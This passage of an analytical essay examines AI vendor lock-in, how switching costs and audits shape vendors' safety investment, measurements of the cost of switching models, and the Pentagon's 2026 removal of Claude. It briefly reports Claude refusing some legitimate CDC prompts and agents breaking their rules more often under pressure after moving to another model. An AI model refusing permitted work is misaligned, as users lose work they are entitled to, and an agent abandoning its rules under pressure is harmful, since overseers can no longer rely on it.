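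A customer that can recover so little has less reason to look for evidence, so it monitors less and finds fewer violations. The vendor then expects fewer penalties and spends less on preventing harm. It keeps its auditability at the required minimum throughout, because doing more would cost money and create evidence against it, and it already has the contract. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance", meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society.

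In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and the other parameters are all 1. The best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes the harm completely.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Chance of evidence, before audit | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching cost, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
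| Lower switching cost and audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |

Auditability is 0.2 in every row, so a buyer who compared only the documentation would see no difference between the three vendors. Cutting s from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and lowers expected harm by 0.10, or about 27 percent. The vendor and customer together spend about 0.03 more, so the cut is clearly worthwhile in this example. It would be less attractive if monitoring were expensive.

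Lock-in explains only part of the shortfall in mitigation. With no switching cost, the same equations give mitigation of about 0.39, which is only about two-thirds of the ideal because detection is still weak. Expected harm is 0.21 in this case, compared with 0.42 when leaving is impossible.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumed formula for effective recourse. The customer never leaves in the model, and s has no unit, so it can't represent a real migration bill. The formula makes sense if a customer gets compensation by threatening to leave. But a customer with a good warranty could recover its loss in court and keep using the system, so lock-in wouldn't reduce its recourse much. The formula also makes every small cut in switching costs useful, whereas a threat to replace a vendor may have no effect until the harm exceeds the tolerated breach.

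### Why strong audit works at any level of lock-in

Neither the vendor nor the customer can reduce Δ. In the example, the last bit of mitigation needed to reach 0.6 costs the vendor 0.6 per unit. The vendor will do that much mitigation only if each unit of harm would otherwise bring an expected penalty of at least 0.6. The minimum auditability provides 0.18 of this, so audit has to provide the other 0.42.

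The customer's monitoring contributes nothing at that point because there is no harm left to find, so the threshold is 0.42 whether s is 1, 9 or 900. The last row of the table combines audit with a lower switching cost, but audit exposure of 1 would have eliminated the harm on its own. Lowering the switching cost helps only when audit is too weak to do that.

The result assumes that the regulator carries out the penalty. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that audit rights need credible enforcement, but their model doesn't let the regulator back down. If detection is certain but the regulator acts on the evidence only one time in five, the vendor chooses mitigation of 0.2 and expected harm is 0.40. That is worse than the first row of the table, where detection is poor but punishment always follows detection. Even with perfect detection, the regulator would have to act at least 60 percent of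 the time to eliminate the harm.

Switching costs needn't discourage a regulator from imposing a fine. But if the penalty is to stop using the vendor, an audit could produce excellent evidence of a breach that the overseer goes on to tolerate. So the claim that audit works at any level of lock-in is safe for fines that a regulator will really impose, but it doesn't carry over to replacement threats. (The model also takes the auditor's independence as given.)

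Liability for the harm itself would also raise mitigation, without relying on evidence that the vendor controls. In the example, liability worth 0.42 would raise it as much as the audit would. Existing law is weaker than this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

### When customers pay for safety

Tsoy considers one provider selling a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training of its own to add, and competes for customers.

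The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them more. Tsoy uses Nash's bargaining rule, so the provider gets a fixed share of what an agency gains over the agency's next best option.

Some made-up numbers show why a better option for the agency needn't affect safety. Suppose the model brings an agency 100 but causes accidents that cost 30, so it is worth 70. If the agency would otherwise go without AI and the two sides split the gain equally, the fee is 35. If the provider cuts the cost of accidents to 20, the model is worth 80 and the fee rises to 40, so the provider earns 5 from the improvement.

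Now suppose a free open-weight model worth 50 to the agency becomes available. The provider's model is worth only 20 more, so the fee falls to 10. Cutting the cost of accidents by 10 raises the fee to 15, so the provider still earns 5 from the improvement. Tsoy argues that rival providers and potential entrants, like open-weight models, lower fees but don't change the reward for investing in safety.

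An agency that actually moves to the open-weight model loses the benefit of the provider's safety work and generally ends up with less safety in total, even after its own training. The provider also has to cover its costs, which gets harder as fees fall. It can spread those costs over all its customers, since each pays a little more for the same improvement.

Earlier models also separate competition from safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that traditional models of product accidents find surprisingly little interaction between market structure and liability policy. It also reports that a firm's concern for its reputation does less to keep products safe when competition is stronger. More choice for customers could therefore make some products less safe, a possibility that neither Tsoy nor Burnat and Davidson account for.

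### The assumptions behind the disagreement

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor gets the same benefit from every customer that adopts. The customer sees how much mitigation the vendor has done, but it doesn't pay more for a safer system or reject an unsafe one that meets the auditability minimum. The vendor's only reason to prevent harm is therefore the threat of penalties, which depend on evidence. In Tsoy's model, the agencies pay for safety, and accidents automatically cost the agencies money without anyone having to detect anything.

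Changing either assumption removes most of the disagreement. If evidence is certain in Burnat and Davidson's model, the switching cost no longer affects the vendor's decision. If Tsoy's agencies couldn't judge a model's safety until after they had agreed the fee, the provider would have little reason to invest in safety. Buyers of AI systems are probably somewhere in between, because they can test for common errors before signing, but rare failures and hidden behaviour are much harder to price.

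The models differ on liability for the same reason. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor mitigates more if it has to pay for harm. In Tsoy's, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

The timing of the negotiation also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model. The two agree how to share revenue before either invests. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. In one of the paper's examples with three specialists, two products became less safe than they would have been with no rule. Tsoy doesn't find this effect. One reason seems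 to be that the provider in Tsoy's model negotiates after investing, so it can charge the agencies for the safety work it has saved them.

Tsoy's result also depends on splitting the gain over the agency's next best option. For markets with several providers, he instead suggests a rule from *Equilibrium Provider Networks* (Ho and Lee, 2019), a study of how health insurers negotiate with hospitals. Under this rule, the supplier gets the lower of the price it would ordinarily negotiate and the price at which the buyer would be just as happy to replace it. Tsoy says this changes only the buyer's outside option and so leaves safety investment the same. That seems wrong when the threat of replacement sets the price.

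If the travel agency has a free model worth 50, it will replace the provider rather than pay more than 20, so the fee is 20 instead of the ordinary 35. Cutting the cost of accidents by 10 raises the fee to 30, so the provider keeps the full 10, where it kept 5 before. If moving to the free model costs the agency 30, the threat of replacement no longer holds the price down, and the provider's reward for the improvement falls back to 5. Under this rule, lock-in weakens the incentive to invest in safety even if customers monitor as closely as before.

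*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) shows that the bargaining rule can determine whether an investment is worthwhile. A chef owns a yacht and runs cruises with a skipper. The skipper can spend 11 on researching a better itinerary, which would raise revenue from 80 to 100. Without a deal, the chef could earn 50 and the skipper 20. If they split the gain from working together equally, the research raises the skipper's income from 25 to 35, which doesn't cover its cost. If the chef's alternative only sets a minimum for her share, she gets 50 with or without the research. The research then raises the skipper's income from 30 to 50, which more than covers its cost.

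The answer reverses again if the skipper's work also improves the yacht. The skipper spends 16, but the chef's alternative rises to 60, so the skipper gains only 10. A vendor could have a similar reason to hold back on safety work that a customer could take to a rival, such as a filter that runs with any model. Portability would then weaken the incentive to do that work while strengthening another incentive.

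Tsoy's model covers only ordinary errors that become less frequent with more training data, not catastrophic risks. Customers also have no commercial reason to pay to prevent harm that falls entirely on other people. Some would pay to have a safeguard removed, and a vendor that did what they wanted would become less safe.

### One vendor and one round

Burnat and Davidson include only one vendor and treat the switching cost as given. Besanson (2026) defends a similar simplification in *The Inference Bottleneck*, which models competition between AI providers and the companies that build on them. He argues that lock-in can tie a customer to one provider even when several compete, and that a single provider is the natural starting point. He also warns that software for routing requests between models may lower switching costs.

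His argument justifies looking at one customer's relationship with one vendor, but not assuming that the vendor chooses a separate level of safety for each customer. A frontier developer may sell the same model to thousands of customers, so one customer's lock-in is unlikely to affect how the developer trains it. The lock-in could affect how fast the developer fixes a problem that only that customer has.

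The game is also played only once, so reputation plays no role. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, and includes users whose strategy depends on trust. In its model, strong punishment favors safe development in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even take over. A locked-in customer can't easily punish a vendor by withdrawing its trust, so lock-in might do more harm when dealings are repeated. But a vendor that wants new customers has a reason to treat its locked-in ones well.

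Burnat and Davidson chose round numbers for the worked example's parameters for convenience. The example shows the direction of the effect within the model, but the 27 percent fall in harm is not an estimate of what easier switching would achieve in a real hospital or ministry.

### Data that would test the predictions

Burnat and Davidson predict that customers with deeper integration and fewer alternatives will monitor less, and that their vendors will do less mitigation while producing the same documentation. They suggest counting the provider-specific pieces in a customer's systems and tracking how often customers switch providers. Monitoring could be measured by how often a customer tests the system and how much it spends looking for failures. Repair records and independent tests would give some idea of how much mitigation a vendor does.

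Counts of reported incidents would be misleading on their own, because a customer that monitors less finds fewer incidents. The recorded number could fall while the real number rises. Researchers would need outside testers to run the same tests on systems whose customers differ in how easily they can leave the vendor.

Burnat and Davidson propose comparing sectors that adopt procurement requirements at different times, customers before and after they change provider, and vendors before and after outsiders gain access for testing. They caution that sectors differ in their underlying risks. Hospitals, for example, may integrate a system deeply and monitor it closely because mistakes are dangerous, which would hide any tendency for lock-in to reduce monitoring.

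The release of a strong open-weight model would help distinguish the theories. Tsoy's model predicts that providers will cut their fees and spend the same on safety. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts more monitoring, followed by more mitigation. If the threat of replacement sets prices, mitigation should rise even where monitoring doesn't. Since a release affects the whole market at once, it would be useful to compare customers that could adopt the new model within weeks with customers that would need a year. This would require invoices, customers' testing logs and vendors' repair times from before and after the release, all of which companies usually keep private.

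## Measurements of what it costs to switch models

The switching cost S in the bargaining formula combines the costs of several separate tasks, and researchers have measured only some of them. They have moved prompts from one model to another, counted the code that programmers changed after a vendor retired a model, and studied what customers buy. Pollsters have also asked executives how hard it was to leave a vendor.

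### What a customer has to redo

Connecting to a different model is now easy. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, takes requests for all of them in the same format, so a developer can switch models by changing a name in the code. Adapting prompts that were tuned to the old model is harder.

Tools and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) are partly portable. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard, lets a new model reach the same database as the old one. But someone has to decide again what the new model may do, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) counts the credentials and access rules attached to these connections among the costs of leaving a vendor.

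Common interfaces help even less with what a model has learned about its customer. Taboga notes that conversation history, and the personalisation built on it, is hard to move between providers. Customers can't take a fine-tuned model with them either, so they have to train the new model on their examples from scratch. Some services also train a short list of numbers for each user, which steers the model towards that user's tastes. A new model may need lists of a different length. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training one small converter for all the lists, which takes less work than relearning every user's tastes.

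Switching models requires full retesting, whatever the interface. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 92. The replacement may have fixed five old mistakes and made three new ones, and a hospital would want to know which three. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that comparisons of model versions usually report only the change in the average. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent, gives the same warning about moving between successive GPT-5 models.

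An interface also doesn't speed up security approval or change staff habits. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had trouble with approvals when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that many candidates failed the company's own checks on bias, licensing and where data is held, or cost too much to host outside the United States. There seem to be no good measurements of what approvals and retraining cost, though they may well be a ministry's largest switching costs.

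### Moving prompts and agents between models

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o on other models, both unchanged and after adapting them. The adaptation method first searches for the best prompts for the old and new models on practice tasks, by repeatedly testing a prompt and having a model rewrite it based on the failures. GPT-5 then compares the two models' best prompts, describes how they differ, and uses the description to rewrite prompts for new tasks.

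The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt when the new model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama, same prompt | Llama, adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

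Moving from GPT-4o to Llama lowered the HumanEval score by 22 points, and adaptation recovered 11 of them. The work of adaptation counts toward S, and the remaining 11-point loss is part of the performance gap, V − W. Adaptation also recovered about half the loss on MBPP and APPS, but only a fifth on xCodeEval. On CodeContests, Llama did better than GPT-4o even before adaptation. GPT-4o might have scored higher with a more carefully tuned prompt, so the lasting gap could be larger than the table shows.

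A customer moving to a stronger model risks much less. OpenAI's o3 solved 49 percent of the CodeContests problems with GPT-4o's prompt, and 56 percent after the prompt was adapted. With the old prompt, o3 beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests. Adapting a prompt can also lower scores. A rival tool, GEPA, cut Llama's HumanEval score to 36 percent, far below its score with the unchanged prompt.

Experiments published in 2026 mostly found smaller losses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped tuned prompts among 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percent compared with the model's ordinary prompt. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), prompts distilled from a model's own reasoning raised its scores by an average of 3.5 points, while prompts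 from other models raised them by 1.3. A customer that switched models but kept its old prompts would therefore lose about two points.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, measured both the performance lost when a prompt is moved to a new model and the labour of rewriting the prompt. It used 128,000 labelled examples from a shopping catalogue, from which models had to extract details such as a laptop's screen size. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. Amazon's Nova Lite scored 75.1 with the unchanged prompt, 76.6 with a prompt that experts had rewritten for it, and 76.5 with an automatically rewritten one. The experts needed about 60 person-days per model. Automation cut this to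 two days of human oversight, with the finished prompt ready in one to six days.

So 60 days of expert work added about a point and a half, and on the larger Nova Premier it added nothing. The researchers found that instructions about the task carried over well, while instructions about output format needed changing. They list the same 60 days for all five models, which suggests the figure was estimated rather than recorded, and the turnaround times leave out governance review and rollout. Some of the automatically rewritten prompts were also expensive to run. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten text prompt gained about half a point but tripled the cost of each request. That extra cost recurs, so it lowers W and doesn't change S.

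The large losses in *PromptBridge* came from moving prompts to a weaker model. GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points on HumanEval when it used Llama's best prompt, but Llama lost nearly 11 when it used GPT-5's. Venkataraman and colleagues likewise found that stronger models gained less from rewritten prompts. If this pattern holds as models improve, prompts will make up less of the switching cost.

There is less evidence about agents. *PromptBridge* tests a team of four agents that recall examples, plan, write code and debug it. Switching the whole team from GPT-4o to Llama lowered its score from 92.7 to 87.6, and adapting the prompts recovered almost none of the loss. Switching only the planning agent lowered the score by 0.6 points. This suggests that an overseer could sometimes switch agents to another model one at a time, which would suit the step-by-step threats that Schelling recommended.

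*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested whether agents kept to their rules after their saved state moved to a different model. After being pressured to break the rules, the agent followed them 97.1 percent of the time on Google's Gemma, 94.5 percent on DeepSeek and 93.8 percent on GLM. An agent that moved from Gemma to GLM would therefore break its rules more than twice as often (6.2 percent of the time instead of 2.9). An overseer that switches because the incumbent refuses a safety demand should test the substitute for such a drop before relying on it to comply.

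### When a vendor retires a model

Vendors regularly withdraw old models, which forces every customer to make at least a small change. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes programmers made in response and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Most changes were small. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines of code, while those that used agents or tools needed 63 and those that searched a store of documents needed 155. Fine-tuned applications needed 693, because their fine-tuning didn't carry over to the new base model. This ordering is consistent with the earlier point about what common interfaces can't transfer between models.

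Kim concludes that an abstraction layer, which is code that lets an application call several vendors in the same way, makes the fix smaller. But the median fix added 20 lines in applications that already had a layer and eight in those without one. Applications with a layer are probably more complicated to begin with, so a fair comparison would have to match them with equally complicated applications that don't have one.

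Lines of code are also a poor measure of labour. Finding the right six lines and checking the result may take a day or a month, and only 4.5 percent of the programmers' notes mentioned a test suite. The sample includes only public projects, some of them probably hobbies, and leaves out anyone who switched without naming the old model. Two people who checked 300 of the matches by hand agreed that only 62 percent were real moves away from a retired model, and Kim adjusted the main estimates for this.

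Kim estimates that programmers made 82 percent of real moves after the shutdown date. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its products, the figure was only 13 percent. Many of the slow movers had only a few lines to change, so their delay does not necessarily mean that switching was difficult.

These forced moves affect bargaining because they impose switching costs even on an overseer that stays with the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent in the first row of the bargaining example retires its model, and moving to the successor would cost the overseer 15 in rewriting and retesting. Tolerating then yields 125 instead of 140, while replacing still yields 130, so replacing becomes the better option. An overseer with a demand to make may therefore benefit from waiting for the next retirement notice.

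Verint switched models for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Its team tested the candidates on public and in-house questions, and had people grade a sample of answers to find out how often the automatic grader was wrong. Verint rejected two open-weight OpenAI models because they did not keep to the required output format. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B also needed a few examples of the format added to the old prompt, but it then gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku, by an estimated 6 to 10 points, at a lower price. Qwen3-32B couldn't process files, so Verint adopted Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as well. Further work on Nova's prompt brought no clear improvement.

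Anthropic's own newer model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored highest, but it cost more and was unavailable in some regions Verint needed. Even the second-best new model scored higher than the old one, so Verint did not have to give up performance to switch. Almost all the work of switching was vetting and testing.

### What executives say about switching

*Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt* (Flanigan, 2026) reports the survey most directly about switching. Between January 30 and February 6, 2026, 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organisations paid at least one AI vendor answered it. The survey comes from Zapier, which sells software that connects applications and AI models, and the article recommends Zapier as the remedy for lock-in.

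Forty-one percent of respondents said a switch would take two to five business days, and 13 percent said one day. Overall, 89 percent expected to finish within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of these, 42 percent said the move went smoothly, and 58 percent said it failed or took significantly more effort than expected.

The answers are compatible, although Flanigan presents them as a conflict between confidence and reality. A move can take twice the expected effort and still finish within four weeks. The survey also groups failed moves with those that were only difficult, so it doesn't show how many companies were unable to switch. An "AI vendor" could be anything from a frontier developer to the maker of a meeting transcriber. Executives also may not know how much work their engineers did.

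The same survey found that 47 percent would lose at least one key business function if their main vendor's services ended tomorrow, and that another 27 percent relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. These answers would matter if a vendor threatened to withdraw overnight, but a customer that plans its own departure can keep the old service running until the new one works.

According to Rallies, an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives found that 71 percent of organisations considered it difficult to switch their main AI vendor. "Difficult" could mean anything from a month of disruption to a year of it, and IBM sells services to companies with this problem.

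### What customers buy

Usage data record what customers pay for rather than their opinions. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. According to MIT Sloan, closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens (a token is roughly a word), and open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance on release. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle writes that closed models took 96 percent of the revenue and cost on average six times as much as competing open ones. Taboga quotes average prices from the study of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, an eightfold difference, so the size of the premium depends on how the average is calculated.

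Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. They also estimated that customers respond only moderately to prices in the short run, with a 10 percent price rise cutting use by slightly more than 10 percent. More firms now use several models, but most still give the bulk of their work to one, which Demirer and colleagues read as a sign of experimentation. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that applications commonly used several models at the same time. Both findings could hold if firms try several models and then settle on a favourite.

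*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, examined which products customers treat as alternatives. It grouped 53 models into 20 products by company and tier and followed them for 27 weeks. When one product's price rose by 10 percent, its use fell by about 8 percent. On average, use rose by 1.3 percent for each other product of the same type (open or closed) and by less than 0.1 percent for each product of the other type. The 8 percent figure depends on an assumption about the size of the whole market, and a different assumption gives 11 percent. The contrast between types was more robust, but Lisk's model allowed only the division between open and closed, so some other division might matter as much.

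Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Weekly use of those models still nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, while use of all other models grew from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. The closed models' share fell mostly because new work went to other models, and existing work may have stayed where it was.

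### Lock-in, quality or inertia

A customer that keeps paying six times the price may be locked in, may be getting something better, or may not have got round to switching. Taboga thinks customers pay for reliability and integration and to avoid the cost of migrating. Integration is a weak explanation for OpenRouter, where switching models takes little technical work. Adjusting prompts and retesting still takes effort there, but the prompt experiments suggest that many customers would lose only a few points by switching between models of similar strength.

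Quality explains more than the 90 percent figure implies, because small differences compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, the completion rate falls to 67 percent. A customer running agents could reasonably pay a lot for that difference, while a customer sorting emails would hardly notice it. Consistent with this explanation, Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated across uses and that demand for intelligence varied widely from one use to another.

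There is also good evidence of inertia. The programmers in Kim's data had to change their code anyway, usually only slightly, yet only 8 percent of those who named a destination went to a different provider. Another 16 percent added a second provider and kept the first. The share that left was about the same whether or not the retirement had broken the application. Some of those who stayed were no doubt satisfied with the vendor's newer model, so inertia need not explain every case. Verint's case also suggests inertia. Qwen3-32B was cheaper and more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, but it was Haiku's approaching retirement that prompted the search.

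Some customers leave completely when the savings are large enough. Taboga cites reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Presumably Lindy expected the move to cost less than it would save, but we can't estimate how much less without knowing how long the move took or how it affected quality.

For ordinary commercial customers, quality and inertia together seem to matter more than technical lock-in. Customers with fine-tuned models or lengthy approvals are in a different position, and OpenRouter's data provide little information about them. Inertia does not raise the tolerated breach, because a customer that stays out of habit can leave as soon as it has a reason to, and a vendor's refusal may be one. A vendor that looks only at how few customers leave could therefore overestimate its leverage and dismiss a credible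 threat to leave.

### How long a lead lasts

No study seems to have systematically measured how long a model keeps an ability that no rival has. Individual releases suggest that leads in general ability last for months. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that Taboga describes as broadly level with o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

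The gap was small again in 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects, it came second to Fable 5, the model at the centre of the government's export order five weeks earlier. Before K3, the best open-weight model had been about five points behind the best closed one.

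A rival model can match another's score without being ready to replace it. K3 ran at less than half the speed of Fable 5, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. American developers also responded with rapid releases of their own. A customer that always needs the best model may never have an equally good alternative for long, even if rivals soon match each model.

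Combined scores can also hide a lead in one narrow ability. In April 2026, a rival that matched Mythos's average score might still have been unable to replace it for hacking. General tests are therefore a poor guide to how long a lead lasts in the cases where a government has the most reason to fear losing a model.

### Filling in the formula

Person-days of rewriting, changed code and retesting belong in S. The executives' answers also concern S, but they can't be turned into amounts. The points a customer still lacks after adapting its prompts belong in V − W, and lead times determine how long that loss lasts. Usage and price data can't be assigned to either term, because a customer may stay with a model either because switching is costly or because the model is better.

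Whether a threat is credible can depend on how long the incumbent's lead lasts. In the first row of the bargaining example, the tolerated breach of 35 a year consisted of 15 for the performance gap and 20 for switching. If the substitute catches up after six months, the total loss from the gap is 7.5, or 3.75 a year over the two years, and the tolerated breach falls to 23.75. The incumbent's refusal did 30 of harm a year, which is above that level, so the overseer would now do better to replace the incumbent. If the incumbent regains its lead with every new release, the tolerated breach stays at 35.

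Automation has a similar effect on S. A customer with ten tasks like Amazon's would need 600 person-days to rewrite its prompts by hand, or 300 a year over two years. If it automated the rewriting and spent two person-days overseeing each task, it would need 10 a year. Automated rewriting does not shorten a nine-month security review, so it helps customers with the most demanding approvals least.

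## A threat carried out: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

When Anthropic, its only approved supplier, refused a demand, the Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude. It then carried out the threat, and the removal took almost eight months. The fullest account of the dispute's early months is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests mostly on undisputed facts.

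### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

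The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The contract, worth up to $200 million, followed in July 2025 and was to run for two years.

Anthropic had less control over the military than over most customers. It supplied a fixed model, which the military ran on systems Anthropic couldn't reach. The company couldn't read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it couldn't have cut off access immediately. Its usage policy was contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic's leverage came from its control over legal permission to use the model, support and future models.

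A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The magazine reported that the hard part was reworking everything built around Claude. It also reported that the department was not yet using Claude to carry out long tasks on its own. That probably made leaving easier, because Kim found that code changes after model retirements were much larger in applications with agents.

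### The demand and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged draft wording for three months.

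On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Letting Anthropic keep its two limits would then have required an exception to that policy, and other vendors could have asked for the same exception.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

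Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He offered to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed it and to help the military move to another provider.

### What each side argued

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

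The Pentagon argued that both terms had too many grey areas for it to debate each case with a private company, Axios reported. On this view, once the military buys a tool, its own standards and procedures should determine how it uses that tool. A Pentagon spokesman also denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, according to Fortune (2026).

If the spokesman was right, the limits would seldom have got in the way, and Amodei said that as far as he knew they never had. In that case, the dispute was mostly about who would decide borderline cases, which could matter a great deal. For example, analysing records that the government has bought legally is lawful, but it is also what Anthropic feared.

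The Pentagon had the stronger argument about whether Anthropic's limits were workable. By Michael's account, Anthropic said in a December meeting that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of them. Anthropic meant this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. Anthropic's argument about the model's reliability was stronger than the Pentagon's, because Anthropic had trained and tested the model. The department's "all lawful purposes" standard doesn't address whether the model can perform a lawful task safely.

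Michael also worried about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael told a podcast that it made him wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next such operation. He took the worry to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", as Fortune (2026) quoted him.

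So the department's dependence on Claude gave it a reason to leave. In the bargaining formula, having no alternative raises the switching cost, which protects the incumbent. But it also raises the harm a refusal could do, because the customer has nothing else to turn to in the middle of a battle, so a supplier that considers only the switching cost will overestimate how safe it is.

How justified Michael's fear was depends on what kind of failure he had in mind. Anthropic had no way to switch off a model that the military was already running, and before the deadline Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation in question. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to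 fix the problem. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions, and the department could test each new model before approving it.

### Essential and dangerous

Amodei called the threats to apply the label and to invoke the Defense Production Act "inherently contradictory". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later made a similar point and cited the proposal to use the Act as evidence that Hegseth did not genuinely fear sabotage.

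The two statements conflict as claims of fact, but they can work together as threats because Hegseth offered them as alternatives. If the department could manage without Claude, it could exclude Anthropic, and if it couldn't, it could take what it needed.

The pair suggests that the department needed Claude enough to mention compulsion, but thought it could eventually do without it. The president's order suggests the same. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. He then gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase it out, and warned Anthropic to be helpful in the meantime or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

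About an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. The government never invoked the Act, but it was threatening to compel Anthropic to help for as long as the handover lasted. Amodei had already offered to help, so the threat may have changed nothing.

There is no public record of why the department preferred the label to the Act. One likely reason is that the department was already running Claude on its own systems, so the Act would have added little beyond legal permission for the two forbidden uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also built safeguards into the models. Removing those, or training the next version, would have required Anthropic's engineers to work willingly. The same article reported that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to Pentagon contracts. The department probably had more to gain from working with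 a willing rival than from compelling Anthropic.

### What dependence bought

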